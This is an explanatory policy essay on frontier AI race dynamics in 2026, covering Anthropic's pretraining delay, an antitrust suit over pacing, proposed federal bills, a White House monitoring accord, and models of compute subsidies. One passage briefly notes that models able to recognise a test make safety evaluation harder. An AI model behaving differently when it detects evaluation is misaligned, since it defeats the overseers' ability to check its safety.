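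Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. The newsletter Tech Trenches stresses that outsiders can't check this, because nobody else knew the original date. It considers the delay probably real, since false statements in a document for investors carry legal penalties. Its author is more suspicious of the timing, because the essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds also had to buy them that day. If investors do reward caution, developers would have a commercial reason to invest in safety that the race models leave out.

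UA.News reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Together they make up perhaps 3% of the company's staff, based on the headcount implied by its revenue figures, and a larger share of its researchers. Frontier developers have rarely given figures for such a shift.

Under another of its new rules, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, its capability researchers would be without the newest model about 12% of the time, and could use the previous one instead. The rule is hard to enforce because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone outside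 will check.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Mowshowitz shares the older objection that a company at the frontier pushes its rivals to advance capabilities as well as safety, and adds that Anthropic's safety standard is too low to justify that effect. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that a company can raise others' safety standards from behind, though less strongly, which weakens the case for staying in front.

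OpenAI responded within hours but did not announce a delay of its own. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and asked every frontier developer to promise never to build superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that their statement set no threshold, date or means of enforcement. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* still described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Anthropic's delay was due to end in January, and Amodei had said he would extend it if the security work was not ready.

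## Would fewer developers, or rules that bind them all, raise safety investment?

Anthropic chose its six-week delay on its own and can end it if a rival gets too far ahead. A more lasting remedy would change what a developer gains or loses by taking less care. In the two-firm example, a firm cuts testing when V × s, the gain from speed, is larger than h, the damage the firm itself suffers. The table shows how four remedies would change that comparison.

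| Remedy | How it could raise safety investment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers | Nobody is close enough to overtake a careful leader | A sole developer still ignores most harm to outsiders |
| Agreement among rivals | All of them slow down together | It may be illegal, and outsiders keep racing |
| Common rule or liability | Cutting corners costs more than it gains | Someone has to detect the cuts |
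| Cheaper computing power | Developers can afford more safety work | They can also afford more capability work |

### Would a sole developer be careful?

Vipra and Korinek set out the safety case for concentration. Competitive pressure may lead producers to release AI products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a market with few producers may take better account of accidents and malicious use. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams for much the same reason. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did.

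A merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would widen the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. On Epoch AI's August scores, the two companies were about three weeks apart, while Moonshot was four and a half months behind Anthropic. In the race models, a leader with a longer lead takes more care. But American regulators can't include Moonshot, a Chinese company, in a merger, and Stafford and colleagues expect a follower a few months behind to gamble.

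Even a company with no rivals would have reasons to hurry. Suppose a sole developer has finished a model, and each month of delay costs it $500 million in profit. A disaster would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $180 billion. Another month of testing is worth it to the company only if it cuts the risk of disaster by at least 2.5 percentage points. With a close rival, the delay might cost a further $1 billion in lost customers, and testing would have to cut the risk by 7.5 points. For a sole developer that had to pay for all the damage, 0.25 points would be enough. Removing the rival lowers the required risk reduction by two-thirds, but it is still ten times what it would be if the company bore the whole loss.

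A sole developer might be more careful than this suggests because it would have more to lose. Its profits would be large and safe, like those of the protected banks that Keeley studied, and it could pay more compensation before going bankrupt. But customers would put less pressure on it, since they would have no other supplier to switch to. In Spence's model, a monopolist adds only the quality that its least committed customers will pay for.

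Vipra and Korinek list several harms of concentration. A dominant producer can restrict supply, raise prices, and use its position to take over the markets of companies that build on its model, and economic power and wealth become more concentrated. The producer may also gain influence over its regulators, which matters more when no one else is left to discipline it. And if much of the economy runs on one model, a single flaw can cause trouble everywhere at once. An attack that might reach a fifth of hospitals if five models were equally popular could reach all of them if there were only one.

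With fewer developers, regulators would also have less information. The economist Andrei Shleifer showed in 1985 how a regulator can judge one monopolist's costs by comparing them with those of similar companies elsewhere. If one developer needs three weeks for a test that another finishes in three days, the regulator can ask why. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published faults they had found in each other's models, which a merged company would have had less reason to do.

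For these reasons, Vipra and Korinek do not recommend creating a monopoly. They expect high training costs to concentrate the market anyway. They propose that competition authorities keep the market open enough for newcomers to challenge the leader, and that regulators treat the leading producers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for price, access and quality, including safety. Keeping the market open partly undermines the safety benefit of concentration, because a leader that newcomers can overtake still gains by moving fast. Most of the extra safety in this plan would come from the quality standards.

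They expected the frontier to become more concentrated, but more companies are close to the leader now than in 2023. High fixed costs keep newcomers out only if sales and investment cannot cover them, and both have grown enormously. A government that wanted fewer developers would therefore have to reduce the number itself, through mergers, licences or limits on chips. Dziuda suggests capping the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would require officials to choose which companies stay.

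### The subscribers' lawsuit

Rivals can also stay separate and agree to slow down, but such an agreement may violate antitrust law, which protects competition. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI, the maker of Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. The Indian Express' *What is antitrust* explains that the plaintiffs treat the chief executives' public support for the essay as an agreement to hold back development. Under such an agreement, subscribers would get fewer improvements for the same price.

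The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down by itself. In the Indian Express's analogy, four carmakers may each lawfully decide to add a safety feature before launching their next car, but they may break the law if they agree not to make faster cars for several years. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer has argued that leaving safety to private agreements among profit-seeking companies is itself dangerous.

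If a court finds that there was an agreement, the outcome could depend on how the court classifies it. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight, a promise to "collectively slow capability development" could fall into the stricter category, and a good safety reason would probably not make it legal. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables would face less legal risk. A 1984 law, which Congress later expanded, gives joint research some protection, but less than a pacing agreement would need.

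In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument much like the one in race models. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

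The 1978 decision limits what a court can weigh. Suppose a year's slowdown costs 100 million subscribers $50 each, or $5 billion, and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion. A legislator could conclude that the slowdown is worthwhile, but a judge following the decision might have to ignore the $10 billion because lower catastrophe risk is not a benefit to competition.

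The plaintiffs still have to show that an agreement exists. Similar behaviour alone does not prove one, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model match each other's pace without an agreement. There has also been little sign of a joint slowdown since September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models within ten days of each other in November, and Anthropic described its pretraining delay as its own choice. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation well before it is decided. A company's lawyers may advise against even telling a rival about a pause.

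The case was still at an early stage in the latest reports. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November, when the suit was still only a proposed class action, the judge refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

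### An exemption for safety

Amodei's essay anticipated the legal problem and suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Some members of Congress had already proposed a narrower measure, the CATS Act. The bill is from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, with Representatives Whiteside and Latta. In endorsements published in July by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), supporters said it would remove antitrust barriers to sharing information about threats, and Google welcomed it as a way to work on common standards and benchmarks. Congress passed a similar exemption for information about cyberattacks in 2015.

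Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would protect companies that share information about AI security risks, as well as companies that coordinate strategies to reduce those risks through delay. The second protection could make some agreements to delay lawful, depending on which risks count as AI security risks.

The exemption's prospects have been poor since September. Senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad one, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). An exemption was still being debated in mid-November. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce,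 the country's largest business lobby, found that nearly all opposed a special law. Many wanted the antitrust agencies to issue guidance instead, for example by telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Smaller companies suspect this is happening again. The French developer Mistral said that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position" by pushing for regulation that favours them. An executive at Proton, a Swiss software company, called the leaders' appeal "totally self-serving". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

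The critics are right that an agreement could raise developers' profits. If all the leaders agreed to cut their spending on computing for training and research by a fifth, Anthropic alone would save more than $1 billion in six months, at its early 2026 rate, without falling behind the others. The race models also predict gains for developers. In the two-firm example, each firm's payoff rises from 30 to 50 when both test fully. Because a cartel also raises its members' profits, higher profits can't distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. But full testing in the example spares outsiders a loss of 40, whereas a cartel makes its customers pay more.

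One reply to the charge of protectionism is that a slowdown by the leaders alone would help followers such as Mistral. If the top four developers waited six months, the others would close much of the gap. The charge is stronger against regulation, which is what Mistral was criticizing, because a safety requirement that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 10% if it earns $500 million.

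Congress could make an exemption harder to abuse by requiring companies to publish their agreement, letting it expire after a year, and requiring companies to move the chips they save to safety research. But the exemption would only permit an agreement, not enforce it. A company that secretly kept training would gain a lead over its partners, and the developers that never signed would eventually set the pace of development.

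### Changing what developers compete on

A rule that binds all developers makes it unprofitable to be careless without changing the number of rivals. In the two-firm table, a firm that cuts its tests gains 20 whatever its rival does, so a fine above 20 would lead both to test. If the regulator caught only one cut in four, the fine would have to be above 80. The firms would still compete for the prize of 100, but by building better models or finding faster ways to run the required tests. The English government did something similar when it fixed hospital prices, and hospitals then competed on quality of care.

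A rule has to cover whatever developers would otherwise sacrifice. In Gan's model, a safety quota with no limit on speed achieves little, because the labs race harder. Developers could also meet a ten-week testing requirement with useless tests. Requiring evidence that a model is safe, as regulators do for drugs, would be better, but nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence for the worst risks.

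Liability avoids part of this problem, because the government doesn't have to specify the tests. In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Business Standard, 2026). If it meant doing what other developers do, competition that weakened everyone's precautions would also lower the legal standard. American courts have sometimes refused to accept common practice as a defence. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugboat owners supplied them at the time.

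The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The government would license the reviewers (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every developer in the American market, so a company that stopped would at least know that its American rivals could be suspended on the same grounds.

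Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December. The proposal is unlikely to become law, because Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. The wider package would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. If Congress weakened the federal version during negotiations, developers could end up with fewer binding duties than before.

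### What the White House accord leaves out

The only new federal commitment developers have made is the one-page White House accord of 29 September. Under its four layers of control, each company monitors its models during training and use and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee makes sure problems are fixed.

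| What a binding common rule would need | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| The same standard for every developer | Regular meetings to agree on standards, with no single testing method |
| An auditor that the developer does not choose | An independent auditor for each company, with none appointed by the government |
| A penalty for breaking it | None |
| Every frontier developer | Five American developers and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips |
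| A limit on speed, or a duty to delay | None |

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It may have slightly more force than that, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and a company that publicly promises audits and then skips them could face such a case.

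The accord's biggest gap after the missing penalty is probably the lack of a common auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that with outside evaluation, a company is at least no longer the only judge of its own safeguards. But each developer picks its auditor, so auditors have the same reason to be lenient as New York's garages. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, but the accord doesn't require other auditors to do the same.

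The meetings on standards could lead to a common rule. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. In the meantime, a White House signature does not protect the companies from antitrust law. In a 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

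Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### When cheaper computing power helps

Governments can also influence safety without telling developers what to do, by changing the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. More safety computing raises the odds that its system causes no disaster, but better performance can lower them. The formula is

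s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ), with p = B × Xₚ^β

where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, p is performance, and Xₛ and Xₚ are the computing power spent on safety and on performance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and so represents the safety tax.

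If a developer doubles both kinds of computing power, s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Safety improves if θ is below α/β and worsens if θ is above it. The table shows a developer that starts with a 20% risk of disaster, with α and β both equal to 0.5.

| Safety tax (θ) | Risk after doubling both kinds of computing power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 26% |

Developers can also change how they split the computing power when its price falls. Jensen and colleagues allow for this and find the same dividing line for identical developers: cheaper computing power makes them safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if θ is above it. (The paper's introduction mistakenly reverses this condition.) Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically at many chosen values, so the result is a well-tested pattern in the model, not a proof.

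The value of θ probably differs between kinds of safety. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic study in which training for helpful and for harmless behaviour scaled similarly as models grew, which suggests a low safety tax for such behaviour. θ may be high for keeping control of much more capable systems, since models that can recognise a test, for example, need more elaborate testing. Cheaper chips could then improve the safety that customers notice while making the more serious dangers worse.

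A government could try to avoid this by paying only for safety work, but a developer can easily reassign its own computing power. Suppose a developer uses 10 of its 100 units for safety and receives 10 free units that it must spend on safety. It can give the free units to its safety team and move its own 10 to capability research. Its safety work then stays the same, while its capability research grows by 10 units. A grant of 30 units would raise safety work to at least 30, because the developer has only 10 of its own to move.

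A government could also subsidize computing power for only one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can spend its cheap computing power on safety. But this also creates a dominant developer, with the problems that Vipra and Korinek describe. The result also assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake would spend some of the subsidy on speed. Small subsidies can make things worse, because they intensify the race without ending it.

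The model supports subsidising the most careful developer only in some cases. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is much harder than its rival does, helping the more worried one is safer. If their views differ only a little, the subsidy often backfires. If they differ instead in how much harm they expect a disaster to do, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one. Putting that developer ahead relieves the pressure on it to cut safety, while its careful rival cuts less when it falls behind. A government that gave Anthropic cheap chips because it has the highest safety grade could make Anthropic safer but the industry more dangerous, if xAI or DeepSeek cut corners to keep up.
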